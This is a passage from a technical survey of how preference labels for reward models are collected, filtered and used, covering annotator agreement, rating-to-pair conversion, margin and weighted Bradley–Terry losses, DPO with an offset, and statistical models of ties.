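Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which has the same end points as Fleiss' kappa but penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement was 0.489 for the raw comparisons, 0.843 after step 2 and 0.878 after step 4.

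Part of this rise would happen even if annotators were guessing. Suppose five annotators see no difference between two answers, and each flips a coin to decide which is "slightly better". At least three must choose the same answer, so Step 1 keeps three matching annotations and the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous preference. This happens 62.5% of the time with four annotators and 25% of the time with three.

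The other steps remove all remaining disagreement about which answer is better. The scale has no zero, so annotations that favor different answers are at least 2 points apart, and step 2 keeps them together only if they are a mixture of −1 and 1. Three such annotations average −0.33 or 0.33, which rounds to 0, so step 4 removes the pair. In every remaining pair, the retained annotators all prefer the same answer, so the kappa of 0.878 reflects only how well they agree about the strength of that preference.

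The filter also removes careless labels, and Wang and colleagues got a better reward model with it than without it. But 0.489 is the better guide to how often two annotators agree. Fitting a joint model to the filtered pairs would produce an estimate of almost no noise in the comparisons.

HelpSteer2's ratings went through a similar process. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 in the initial collection to 0.706 after Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three closest scores. It rose to 0.791 after they dropped pairs with a wide spread of scores. In total, they and their contractor, Scale AI, discarded about half of the annotations.

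Step 4 deletes the pairs that annotators found hardest to separate, and the ratings had no such step, so the gap between 0.878 and 0.791 does not show that the comparisons were much more reliable than the ratings. It is fairer to compare 0.843 with 0.791, though the two scales have different numbers of points.

### How closely the two labels match

The correlation of 0.90 mentioned earlier, between differences in helpfulness scores and preferences, covers all 9,125 pairs. Most slight preferences (58.0%) came with a difference of 1 point, and 93.4% of strong ones came with a difference of 3 or 4. The percentages that Wang and colleagues published also imply this breakdown:

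| | Overall preference | No overall preference |
|---|---|---|
| Different helpfulness scores | 65.8% | 7.4% |
| Same helpfulness score | 12.2% | 14.6% |

Annotators showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of the pairs with equal scores. These pairs are the 12.2% in the table. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that comparisons can separate answers that a five-point scale cannot. That is probably true to some extent, since two answers can both deserve a 3 without being equally good.

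Still, 45.5% overstates the effect. The reported score differences are whole numbers, which suggests that Wang and colleagues rounded the averages. If so, answers averaging 2.67 and 3.33 would both count as 3, even though their ratings differed. The rule about choosing the shorter answer would also produce consistent preferences between equally good answers.

Annotators who guessed at random would still give a "consistent" preference about 40% of the time. This estimate assumes that about one pair in five had five annotators and the rest had three, which fits the average of 3.41. The real chance figure may be lower, because pairs got extra annotators when the first three disagreed strongly, and the filter probably removed many of those pairs. There is better evidence that the comparisons add something, because they improved a reward model already trained on the ratings, while the same ratings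 converted into pairs did not.

In the opposite corner of the table, 7.4% of pairs had different scores but no overall preference. Converting the ratings into comparisons would give each of these pairs a winner. They make up about a tenth of all pairs with different scores.

The correlation of 0.90 would probably have been lower if different people had given the ratings and the comparisons, since one person's opinions affect both labels. For example, suppose the true gaps between answers have a variance of 2, each annotator's personal opinion of a gap adds a variance of 1, and random errors add 0.25 to each label. If each label is averaged over three annotators, the two labels have a correlation of 0.97 when the same people give both and 0.83 when different people do.

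Asking for the ratings first also adds anchoring, because annotators probably try to make their comparisons consistent with the scores they have just given. The ratings were also partly relative, since Wang and colleagues had annotators score the two answers in succession so that a much better answer would get a much higher score. This should make the gap between the two scores more accurate, but any contrast effect between the answers makes ratings less comparable across prompts.

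The second answer also did better in both the comparisons and the ratings. It won 41.6% of comparisons against 36.5% for the first, and it had the higher helpfulness score in 39.3% of pairs against 33.9%. Either stronger models wrote more of the second answers or annotators favoured the answer they read last. Checking the ratings against the comparisons can't show which, because the second answer's lead is about the same in both.

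Infinity-Chat avoids some of these problems by putting ratings and comparisons in separate tasks, with 25 people judging each item. Its prompts are open-ended, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and people often disagree about the answers. This makes it useful for measuring how noisy each kind of label is. But with 25 labels per item, it covers only 750 rated answers and 500 compared pairs, very few for training a reward model. Even with 25 votes, the standard error of an evenly split vote is 10 percentage points.

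### Turning ratings into pairs

Many developers have ratings but want to train on comparisons, so they convert the ratings. UltraFeedback (Cui et al.) is a large example. It collected four answers to each of 63,967 prompts from a pool of 17 language models. GPT-4 then scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. UltraFeedback had GPT-4 score all four answers to a prompt together to keep its standards from changing between runs. These absolute ratings are therefore partly relative, as in HelpSteer2.

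UltraFeedback averages each answer's four GPT-4 scores and, in each pair of answers, marks the one with the higher average as preferred. Each prompt has four answers and so six possible pairs, which makes about 383,800 pairs in total, but the dataset has 340,025. Ties probably explain most of the missing 11%. One extra point for honesty raises an answer's average by a quarter point, which can be enough to decide a comparison. Averaging also assumes that a point for honesty is worth the same as a point for helpfulness.

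To see what conversion does, take four people who rate answers X and Y from 1 to 5:

| Ratings of X | Ratings of Y | Averages | Converted pair | Individual raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4.0 and 4.0 | None | All see a tie |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5.0 and 1.0 | X is better | All prefer X |
| 5, 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.5 and 3.0 | X is better | One prefers X, three see a tie |
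| 5, 2, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 and 2.5 | X is better | One prefers X, two prefer Y, one sees a tie |

The first pair disappears, so we lose both the information that X and Y were equally good and any fine distinction a direct comparison might have found. The other three pairs become identical, although the raters were unanimous in one and mostly indifferent in another.

In the last two rows, the conversion turns a half-point difference in average rating into a preference. If the noise in each rating has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two averages of four ratings has a standard error of 0.57. The average ratings of two equally good answers would then differ by at least half a point nearly 40% of the time. In the last row, most of the raters who had a preference favored the answer that the converted label marks as worse, because one person's 4-point gap outweighs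 two gaps of 1 point.

Converting each person's ratings separately avoids that reversal. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) counted each annotator's judgement as a separate vote and left out ties. In the last row, Y would win by two votes to one. But in the third row, X would win by one vote to none, which looks unanimous even though three of the four raters saw no difference. Counting each tie as half a vote for each response would give X 62.5% of the vote.

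No version of the conversion preserves the level of the ratings, so the pairs lose whatever the ratings contained about the prompt constants.

Developers still disagree about whether a language model judge should rate answers or compare them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), the judge scores each answer independently from 1 to 5 on the same four aspects as in UltraFeedback, and the scores determine which answer in a pair is better. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, uses direct comparisons even though they cost more, because separate scoring often gave similar answers identical scores. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people's ratings also produced more ties than their comparisons did.

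### PRISM: ratings that also make a choice

A finer scale reduces exact ties. In PRISM, participants from 75 countries wrote their own prompts, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. Kirk and colleagues gave no instructions about what makes an answer good, because they wanted to record differences in people's values.

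The model with the highest score continued the conversation, and the software broke ties at random. The ratings therefore served partly as a choice between models, although nobody answered a separate comparison question. In later turns, participants rated two answers from the chosen model. These answers were more alike, and their scores were closer together.

Kirk and colleagues preferred ratings partly because researchers can convert ratings into rankings but not rankings into ratings. They accept that scores are less comparable between people than rankings are. Pairing responses from one person's conversation avoids this problem, because that person's tendency to score harshly or leniently affects both scores equally.

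However, on a slider with 100 positions, a slip of the hand can turn a tie into a preference. When Kirk and colleagues used the ratings to rank models, they applied a tie threshold of 5 points, so a score of 70 would beat a 60 but tie with a 67. Such a threshold removes some accidental preferences along with some real but small ones. Researchers still use the dataset, for example to train models for individual users in *PRISM-X* (2026).

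### HelpSteer3: graded comparisons, with ratings in a companion set

HelpSteer3-Preference is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2-Preference and adds code, science and 13 languages besides English. More than 6,400 annotators used the same six grades and "neither response is valid" option. Wang and colleagues dropped a pair if even one annotator chose that option. They released the pairs with an overall preference of 0 but didn't train on them.

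The grades may not mean the same thing throughout the dataset. Scale AI's annotators judged the general, science and code pairs, and their overall preferences cluster around "better" in one direction or the other. Annotators from another company, Translated, judged the multilingual pairs, and their preferences cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers more alike. If the first explanation is right, "better" indicates a smaller difference in quality when it comes from Scale AI's annotators than when it comes from Translated's.

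The dataset itself has no ratings, but a companion release contains written feedback on the same prompts and answers (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3*). Each comment had to begin by calling the answer not, slightly, partially, mostly or perfectly helpful, which amounts to a five-point rating. The feedback covers 81,642 answers, so matching it to the comparisons could give both ratings and a comparison for up to about 40,000 pairs. Annotators wrote about the two answers in succession and could review both before finishing, so these ratings are partly relative too. Wang and colleagues also kept only the three comments per answer that agreed most, and removed answers on which even those three disagreed widely.

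## Margins and weights taken from ratings

The plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores the grade in a graded comparison, so "slightly better" and "much better" both count as "better". Most developers train on graded comparisons this way. Lambert notes that using preference strength has improved some reward models but has not become standard practice.

### Four losses for one pair

Let $g$ be the reward the model predicts for the preferred answer minus the reward it predicts for the rejected one. Let $m$ be the rater's strength of preference (1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better"). The loss without $m$ is $-\log\sigma(g)$, and there are three common ways to include $m$.

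The margin loss subtracts the strength inside the logistic function:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma(g-m).$$

It comes from Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, who wanted larger reward gaps where raters saw larger differences. The scaled loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced with HelpSteer2-Preference, multiplies the plain loss by the strength instead:

$$L_{\text{scaled}}=-m\log\sigma(g).$$

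This has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the data three times. A soft label replaces the certain verdict "A won" with a probability $t$ that A is better:

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-t\log\sigma(g)-(1-t)\log\sigma(-g).$$

The developer has to choose a $t$ for each grade. One natural choice is $t=\sigma(m)$, which gives 73%, 88% and 95% for the three grades. If several raters judge each pair, the developer can use their vote share as $t$.

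Suppose raters call A "much better" than B, but the model predicts a gap of only 1. The plain loss is 0.31, the margin loss 2.13, the scaled loss 0.94 and the soft-label loss 0.36. Training follows the slope of the loss rather than its value, so the table also shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider at four gap sizes.

| Loss, for strength 3 | Value at gap 1 | Push at gap −3 | Push at gap 1 | Push at gap 3 | Push at gap 6 |
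|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Margin | 2.13 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Scaled | 0.94 | 2.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Soft label, 95% | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

Wang and colleagues criticise the margin loss for its high value (2.13) on a pair that the model already ranks correctly, and suggest that this could drive the model away from correct predictions. But the gradient on that pair widens the gap between the two scores, and it is only slightly larger than under the scaled loss (0.88 against 0.81). The margin loss can spoil a correct ranking only indirectly, when widening the gap for one pair changes model parameters that also affect other pairs.

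The two losses differ more at the other gaps. The scaled loss pushes hardest on strong preferences that the model gets backwards, where its push reaches 2.86. The margin loss never pushes harder than 1, but its push is still 0.5 when the gap reaches 3, so it keeps widening the gap past the margin. Only the soft label has a gap at which the push falls to zero. That gap is 3, and the soft label narrows any wider gap.

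### What the losses do when pairs conflict

Most of the effect of a strength label comes from conflicts between pairs, because a network can't satisfy every label. For example, a reward model that can use only length must assign the same reward gap to two pairs with the same difference in length, even if the longer answer is much better in one pair and slightly worse in the other.

| Loss | Best gap in favour of the longer answer |
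|---|---|
| Plain | 0 |
| Margin | 1 |
| Scaled | 1.10 |
| Soft label | 0.45 |

Under the plain loss, the pairs cancel out, while the other three losses favor the stronger preference. The margin result is half the difference between the two strengths, $(3-1)/2$. The scaled result is the logarithm of their ratio, $\log 3$.

Doubling the strengths to 6 and 2 leaves the scaled result at 1.10, because only the ratio of the weights matters, but doubles the margin result to 2. A margin is in units of reward, so using 3 for "much better" assumes that grade is worth 3 units of reward. The joint models described earlier estimate this conversion from data, whereas a margin loss normally fixes it in advance.

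### Margins from ratings and margins from grades

For *Llama 2*, Touvron and colleagues had annotators choose the better of two answers and then call it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". Each grade had its own margin. Lambert illustrates the margin with two absolute ratings, which Touvron and colleagues did not have: if the preferred answer scored 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin is 3.

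Margins from ratings and margins from graded comparisons have different errors. When different people rate the two answers, a difference in their severity can turn a true gap of 2 into a margin of 0. In a graded comparison, one person judges both answers, so severity cancels. Tied ratings also give a margin of 0, even if the rater would prefer one of the answers. But a grade depends on where the rater draws the line between "better" and "much better", which can differ between people.

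Wang and colleagues trained one language model by plain DPO on the HelpSteer2 comparisons and another on pairs made from the helpfulness ratings. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges answers against a reference model's, the model trained on comparisons had a length-adjusted win rate of 40.4%, and the one trained on converted ratings had 32.6%. The standard errors were about 1.7 and 1.4 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But plain DPO uses only the direction of each preference, so the result doesn't show that grades also make better margins.

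The reward-model result mentioned earlier supports the same conclusion. A model first trained on the ratings scored 93.7 on RewardBench after further training with the scaled loss on graded comparisons, and 92.9 when the comparisons were converted from ratings, though the converted pairs gave that model little new information.

### Direct preference optimisation with an offset

A margin also works without a separate reward model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put it into the DPO loss:

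$$L=-\log\sigma(\hat r_{\text{preferred}}-\hat r_{\text{rejected}}-\Delta),\qquad \hat r=\beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\rm ref}}.$$

The offset $\Delta$ is $\alpha f(s_{\text{preferred}}-s_{\text{rejected}})$, where $s$ is a score for each answer, $f$ is an increasing function, and $\alpha$ controls how much the scores affect the offset. When $\alpha=0$, the method is ordinary DPO.

The derivation starts by adding independent Gumbel noise to each reward. The difference between two such noises follows a logistic distribution, so the chance that the preferred answer's noisy reward exceeds the other's by more than $\Delta$ is exactly $\sigma(\hat r_{\text{preferred}}-\hat r_{\text{rejected}}-\Delta)$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

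That probability doesn't quite match what a grade means. Under this reading, "slightly better" with an offset of 1 means that the noisy gap was more than 1, which is also true of every "much better" pair. But a rater who chooses "slightly better" also means that the gap was not large. The offset loss leaves out this upper limit, while models with thresholds learned from data include it.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small 2019 language model, to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier to supply both the preferences and the offsets. They ran each method many times and looked for runs that no other run beat on both positive sentiment and closeness to the starting model. The offset version accounted for all of these runs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% with 7,500. These were ideal conditions, because the same classifier also judged the results. In a summarisation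 task with people's ratings as scores, the offset version's summaries also beat human-written ones more often than DPO's did, on average across sampling settings.

The effect of a margin in DPO depends heavily on $\beta$. Wang and colleagues used margins of 1, 2 and 3 with $\beta=0.001$ in their best margin run. To produce a reward gap of 3, training would have to change the log-odds between the two answers by 3,000, which is hardly plausible. If the gaps stay near zero, the margins only change the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap, to 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95 for the three grades. The margin loss then acts like a mild weight, giving the strongest pairs 1.3 times the influence of the weakest, while the scaled loss gives them three times as much.

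Plain, margin and scaled DPO performed about equally well. They scored 40.4%, 41.1% and 41.0% on AlpacaEval 2.0, with standard errors of about 1.7 points, and 52.8%, 52.6% and 52.9% on Arena-Hard.

### Weights described as margins

Researchers don't use the word "margin" consistently. Wang and colleagues describe their scaled loss as moving the "margin term" outside the logarithm, and Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) call that loss margin-based in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*.

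INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, was trained with weights that can be mistaken for margins. Yang, Qu and Tan (2024), in *INF Outcome Reward Model*, had GPT-4o grade the difference between the answers in about 80,000 pairs. They first gave the grades values of 1, 2 and 3, then changed them to 1, 3 and 10. These values multiply the loss, so one "much better" pair counts as much as ten "slightly better" ones. If the 10 were a margin instead, the gradient would still be at half its maximum when the preferred answer already scored 10 points higher, a gap that corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1 in its favor.

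INF-ORM led RewardBench in December 2024 with a score of 95.1. Yang, Qu and Tan report that the wider spread of weights helped, but give no figures. They also enlarged the network's final layer and averaged two trained models that had scored 94.3 and 94.4, so we can't tell how much of the result came from the weights.

### The matched comparison

Wang and colleagues' comparison on HelpSteer2-Preference is the fairest test of the losses on reward models. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss on the same 6,766 pairs, without first training it on ratings. RewardBench's overall score is the average of its four category scores.

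| Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the scaled loss uses preference strength most effectively. It scored highest, but its 1.2-point lead is less reliable than it looks.

The researchers used RewardBench both to choose the models and to score them. For each loss, they tried three learning rates and saved a checkpoint every ten steps. They ran RewardBench on the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, then reported the best score. Each number in the table may therefore be the highest of about twelve. This inflates all three scores, probably by similar amounts, but luck in the selection can also change the differences between them.

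RewardBench is also a finite sample. For a model that gets 92% of its 2,985 tasks right, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times0.08}{2985}}\approx0.005,$$

or half a point. If the errors of two models were independent, the standard error of the difference between them would be 0.7 points, and 1.2 points would be only 1.7 standard errors. Because the models answered the same tasks, the true figure is probably smaller, but calculating it requires knowing how often they disagreed.

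Neither calculation includes the variation between training runs. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues removed 42 prompts that shared a run of seven words with RewardBench prompts and retrained the best model they had before weight extrapolation. Its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. Some of the fall may reflect the overlap, but a change of 0.4 points from removing so few prompts suggests that chance differences between training runs can produce small leads.

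The margin loss scored 4.1 points higher than the plain loss on safety and 3.1 points lower on reasoning, and the two tied overall. A developer who cared mostly about reasoning would have chosen the plain loss.

*Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared several losses on a larger collection of pairs and found that the plain Bradley–Terry loss gave the best balance across the same four categories. This is compatible with the scaled result, because the Skywork pairs had no strength labels until Yang, Qu and Tan added them. RewardBench has also become less reliable. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) excludes it from one average because of known contamination of training data.

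### Small gains at Meta

Touvron and colleagues tested margins on a much larger scale, with more than a million comparisons of their own. Their small margins were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and their large ones were 3, 2, 1 and 0. The helpfulness reward model picked the preferred answer in 62.5% of test pairs without a margin, 63.0% with the small margins and 62.9% with the large ones. The large margins improved accuracy when the answers were clearly different and reduced it when they were similar.

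Accuracy rose by half a percentage point. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 test examples from each weekly batch of data. If there were ten batches, the standard error of each accuracy would also be about half a point, although testing every version on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta later removed the margin because it helped less as the amount of data grew. We would expect this if a network can estimate the gap in quality between responses by pooling single votes, since explicit labels of preference strength should then add less as votes accumulate. Preference strength may matter more in HelpSteer2-Preference, which has fewer than 7,000 training pairs.

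Meta still made some use of preference strength, since it also filtered out pairs with similar answers. This is a crude version of the scaled loss that gives the weakest preferences a weight of zero. The final *Llama 2* helpfulness model agreed with raters on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs but only 54.7% of "negligibly better / unsure" ones, so some of the labels in the second group must be close to random. Wang and colleagues make the same argument for their scaled loss. They say raters make more mistakes on slight preferences, so giving those preferences less weight reduces the effect of the mistakes.

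### Asking which preference is stronger

Grades can also drift. Suppose a rater calls one answer "much better" in the morning only if the gap exceeds 3, but by the afternoon a gap of 2 is enough. A pair with a true gap of 2.5 gets a margin of 2 in the morning and 3 in the afternoon. Severity still cancels between the two answers, but scale drift now affects the thresholds between grades.

Chittepu and colleagues avoid grades by asking for a comparison of two preferences. The labeller sees that A beat B and that C beat D, and says which preference is stronger. If the first is stronger, the loss uses the model's current gap for the weaker pair as the margin:

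$$L=-\log\sigma\big((r_A-r_B)-\text{fixed}[\,r_C-r_D\,]\big).$$

"Fixed" means that training treats the second gap as a constant. Otherwise the model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference. The margin can also grow without limit during training, so Chittepu and colleagues cap it and calculate it from a slowly changing copy of the model.

In principle, this question avoids the drift in the example. The rater judges both gaps at once, so the answer doesn't depend on a threshold between "better" and "much better", and a personal stretch factor multiplies both gaps equally. The question also links different prompts, which matters for a policy that has to trade off the quality of a medical answer against that of a trivial one. The prompt constants remain unknown, as with every loss in this section.

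People may not be able to answer the question reliably, because they have to read two prompts and four answers, then decide whether a factual error matters more than poor organisation. Chittepu and colleagues did not test this with human labellers. In their main experiment they worked out which preference was stronger from UltraFeedback's scores, which are absolute ratings from a language model, so any drift in those ratings would carry over into the labels.

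They trained Llama-3.2-3B with DPO six times per method. One version paired preferences at random, and another paired every preference with the same number of weaker ones. The table shows the win rate against plain DPO, as judged by a larger reward model.

| Source of strength | Test accuracy | RewardBench | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain DPO) | 71.2% | 75.5 | – |
| Score difference as margin | 71.9% | 77.5 | 61.3% |
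| Score difference as weight | 72.1% | 77.1 | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, random pairs | 71.1% | 78.9 | 62.4% |
| Compared preferences, equal use | 80.0% | 76.7 | 57.8% |

The 80.0% accuracy is misleading. When Chittepu and colleagues replaced the labels in that version with random ones, accuracy rose slightly, so the gain came from how they sampled preferences. The random-pair version got worse with random labels, which shows that its labels carried information.

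Random pairing adds a weight to the method's margin, because only the stronger preference in each pair trains the model. A preference in the strongest tenth of the data is the stronger one in about 95% of its pairs, and one in the weakest tenth in about 5%, so the model trains on the strongest tenth about 19 times as often as the weakest.

In this experiment, reward models trained with the margin loss and the scaled loss ranked answers almost equally well, but the margin loss led to much better generated answers. Wang and colleagues had found that the scaled loss gave better rankings but made no clear difference to generated answers. These experiments don't establish that either loss is generally better.

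Chittepu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare preferences directly, with 5,000 preferences as the training data. Excluding ties, its answers matched the order of the UltraFeedback score differences 75.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training on these comparisons gave a win rate of 62.2%, against 56.9% for margins from score differences. On AlpacaEval 2.0 the difference was within the margin of error (11.1% against 10.4%), and all methods scored about the same on RewardBench. These results are encouraging for collecting such comparisons directly, but a single language model answering separate queries may not drift in its judgments as a tired person does.

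### Inferring strength without asking

A rater's behaviour may also show how strong a preference is. People tend to choose faster when they strongly prefer one option, but some people are faster than others. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) therefore compares response times only within a group, such as one annotator's choices, and uses only their order.

ResponseRank sorts each group's comparisons from strongest to weakest and adds a dummy item with a score of 0 at the bottom. It then applies the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. The model picks the top item with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, then picks the next from those that remain. Here each "item" is a whole comparison, and its score is the predicted reward gap $g$. For two comparisons, with the first stronger, the probability of the ranking is

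$$\frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1}+e^{g_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2}+1}.$$

With gaps of 2 and 1, the loss is 0.72. If the model swaps the gaps, the loss rises to 1.53, even though both preferred answers still get the higher reward. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to plain Bradley–Terry, so developers can include pairs that have no strength signal.

In simulations where each group had a different speed, ResponseRank matched a plain Bradley–Terry model while using 61–83% of the data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a dataset with 227 crowd workers and four annotations per pair, training each version 30 times. Response time did not help, which they suggest is because the workers also had to grade and explain their choices, lengthening the recorded times.

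Using the workers' stated strength of preference, "slight" or "clear", raised the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). This is disappointing for graded comparisons, because sorting each annotator's comparisons separately should have removed differences in how annotators distinguish "slight" from "clear". But with only two grades, many comparisons tie.

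Agreement among the four annotators worked much better, raising the score by 3.0 points. It doesn't rely on a strength scale, which could drift. However, like any vote share, it doesn't measure how much the difference matters. The main comparison also lacks a Bradley–Terry model that uses the vote shares as soft labels, so the benefit may come from the extra votes and not from ranking them.

Sorting within groups removes drift between groups, but not drift within a group. Suppose an annotator takes 12 seconds over a clear choice in the morning and, after speeding up, 8 seconds over a close one in the afternoon. If both fall in one group, ResponseRank treats the close choice as the stronger preference because it was faster. Using a separate group for each session would help, but not if the annotator speeds up within a session.

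Other methods avoid rater drift by taking the margin from the model itself. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (Qin, Feng and Yang, 2024) adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model for role-playing chatbots, uses the difference between the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the preferred and rejected answers.

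Such margins bring in the model's own biases instead. The formula in *ChARM* sums log-probabilities over all the words of an answer, so a longer answer normally gets a lower total. Unless the code averages over words, a long rejected answer will make the margin large, and a long preferred answer can make it negative. *ChARM* reports a 13% improvement in ranking over plain Bradley–Terry, but its method also adds a second training loss and automatically selected data, so the margin may account for only part of the improvement.

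## Ties and degrees of preference

The margin and scaled losses need a winner in every pair, but raters often see no real difference between two answers. How a developer should handle a tie depends on what kind it is.

### Four kinds of tie

| What happened | What it shows about the gap in quality | What it shows about the level |
|---|---|---|
| A rater called the answers equal | Too small for that rater to notice | Nothing |
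| A rater gave both answers a 3 | Less than the width of one step on the form, apart from noise | Both are around 3 |
| Raters disagreed and their grades averaged zero | Raters see gaps in opposite directions, perhaps large ones | Nothing |
| A rater chose "both bad" | Nothing | Both are below a minimum standard |

Suppose five people find a blunt answer much better than a gentle one (a grade of 3) and five find it much worse (−3). The average is zero, just as it is when all ten see no difference. A model that gives each answer a single reward fits both cases best by scoring the two answers equally, but in the first case half the users will be unhappy whichever answer they all get. The form used to collect HelpSteer2-Preference had no tie option, so no annotator marked any of its zero-average pairs as a tie.

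Counting "both bad" as a tie causes a different error. It pulls the reward of a dangerous answer towards that of a merely useless one, although the rater didn't judge the gap between them.

### One threshold

In 1967 the statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to stated ties. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) recount in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, they reasoned that a judge's senses may not be sharp enough to detect a small difference. Let $g=r_A-r_B$ be the reward gap. The rater perceives $g$ plus logistic noise, picks A if the result is above a threshold $\alpha$, picks B if it is below $-\alpha$, and otherwise declares a tie:

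$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma(g-\alpha),\qquad P(B\succ A)=\sigma(-g-\alpha),$$
$$P(\text{tie})=1-\sigma(g-\alpha)-\sigma(-g-\alpha).$$

Authors often write $\nu=e^{\alpha}$, which turns the first formula into $\pi_A/(\pi_A+\nu\pi_B)$, with $\pi=e^r$. When $\nu=1$, ties have zero probability and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Roger Davidson started from a different requirement in 1970. He wanted the odds between a win for A and a win for B to stay at $\pi_A/\pi_B$, as in Bradley–Terry, whether or not the form offers a tie. He then made the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning. The three outcomes therefore have probabilities in the ratio $\pi_A : \pi_B : 2\nu\sqrt{\pi_A\pi_B}$, and dividing by their total gives

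$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{2\nu e^{g/2}}{e^{g}+1+2\nu e^{g/2}}.$$

At a gap of 0, the chance of a tie is $(\nu-1)/(\nu+1)$ under Rao–Kupper and $\nu/(\nu+1)$ under Davidson. Chen and colleagues assume that equally good answers tie half the time, which gives $\nu=3$ for Rao–Kupper and $\nu=1$ for Davidson. *Probabilistic Models over Ordered Partitions with Application in Learning to Rank* (2010) leaves out Davidson's factor of 2, so its version needs $\nu=2$ for the same tie rate.

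| Gap | Rao–Kupper: A wins | Tie | B wins | Davidson: A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 1 | 47.5% | 41.5% | 10.9% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 87.0% | 11.4% | 1.6% | 66.8% | 29.8% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 90.7% | 9.0% | 0.2% |

Davidson's model predicts far more ties at wide gaps. With $\nu=1$, it gives the same probabilities as a rater who judges each pair twice, with half the usual gap each time, and declares a tie if the two judgements disagree.

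### Whether to force a choice

HelpSteer2-Preference left out the tie option so that every label would fit the plain Bradley–Terry loss and raters would have a reason to look harder. Rao and Kupper's model supports this choice if raters act on faint impressions. A rater who perceives a gap of 0.3 in A's favor would call a tie if allowed to, but would pick A if forced to choose. If raters choose this way, the chance of picking A is exactly $\sigma(g)$, and the Bradley–Terry model recovers the true gap $g$.

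Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, assume instead that raters flip a coin when they see a tie. At a gap of 1 and $\nu=3$, A then wins 47.5% of the time plus half of 41.5%, or 68.3%, and a Bradley–Terry model would estimate the gap as 0.77. In general the estimate is

$$\hat g=g+\log\frac{2\nu+(1+\nu^2)e^{-g}}{1+\nu^2+2\nu e^{-g}}.$$

The second term always shrinks the gap, by at most $\log\frac{1+\nu^2}{2\nu}$, which is 0.51 here. Small gaps lose about a quarter of their size, and a gap of 3 falls to 2.54. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the best answer to a prompt stays the same, but the shrinkage matters when a policy has to trade one prompt off against another.

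The disagreement is about how people choose when they can't mark a tie. A developer could test this by having raters label pairs with a tie option and then choose a winner in each tied pair. If those second choices match other people's choices more than half the time, they contain information. Liu, Ge and Zhu describe this procedure but had no human labels to test it on. The best available hint is that the *Llama 2* reward model agreed with raters at a near-chance rate on their weakest preferences. This suggests that the raters were mostly guessing, although the model's own mistakes also reduce agreement.

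Many developers discard ties. Chen and colleagues cite Llama 3 and Qwen2, whose teams ran DPO only on pairs with a clear winner. Discarding ties can also bias the estimated gap, depending on which model describes the ties. When the true gap is 1, the odds in favour of A among raters who choose are 2.72 to 1 under Davidson, which is the correct Bradley–Terry value, but 4.35 to 1 under Rao–Kupper, which raises the estimated gap to 1.47.

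### Counting a tie as half a win

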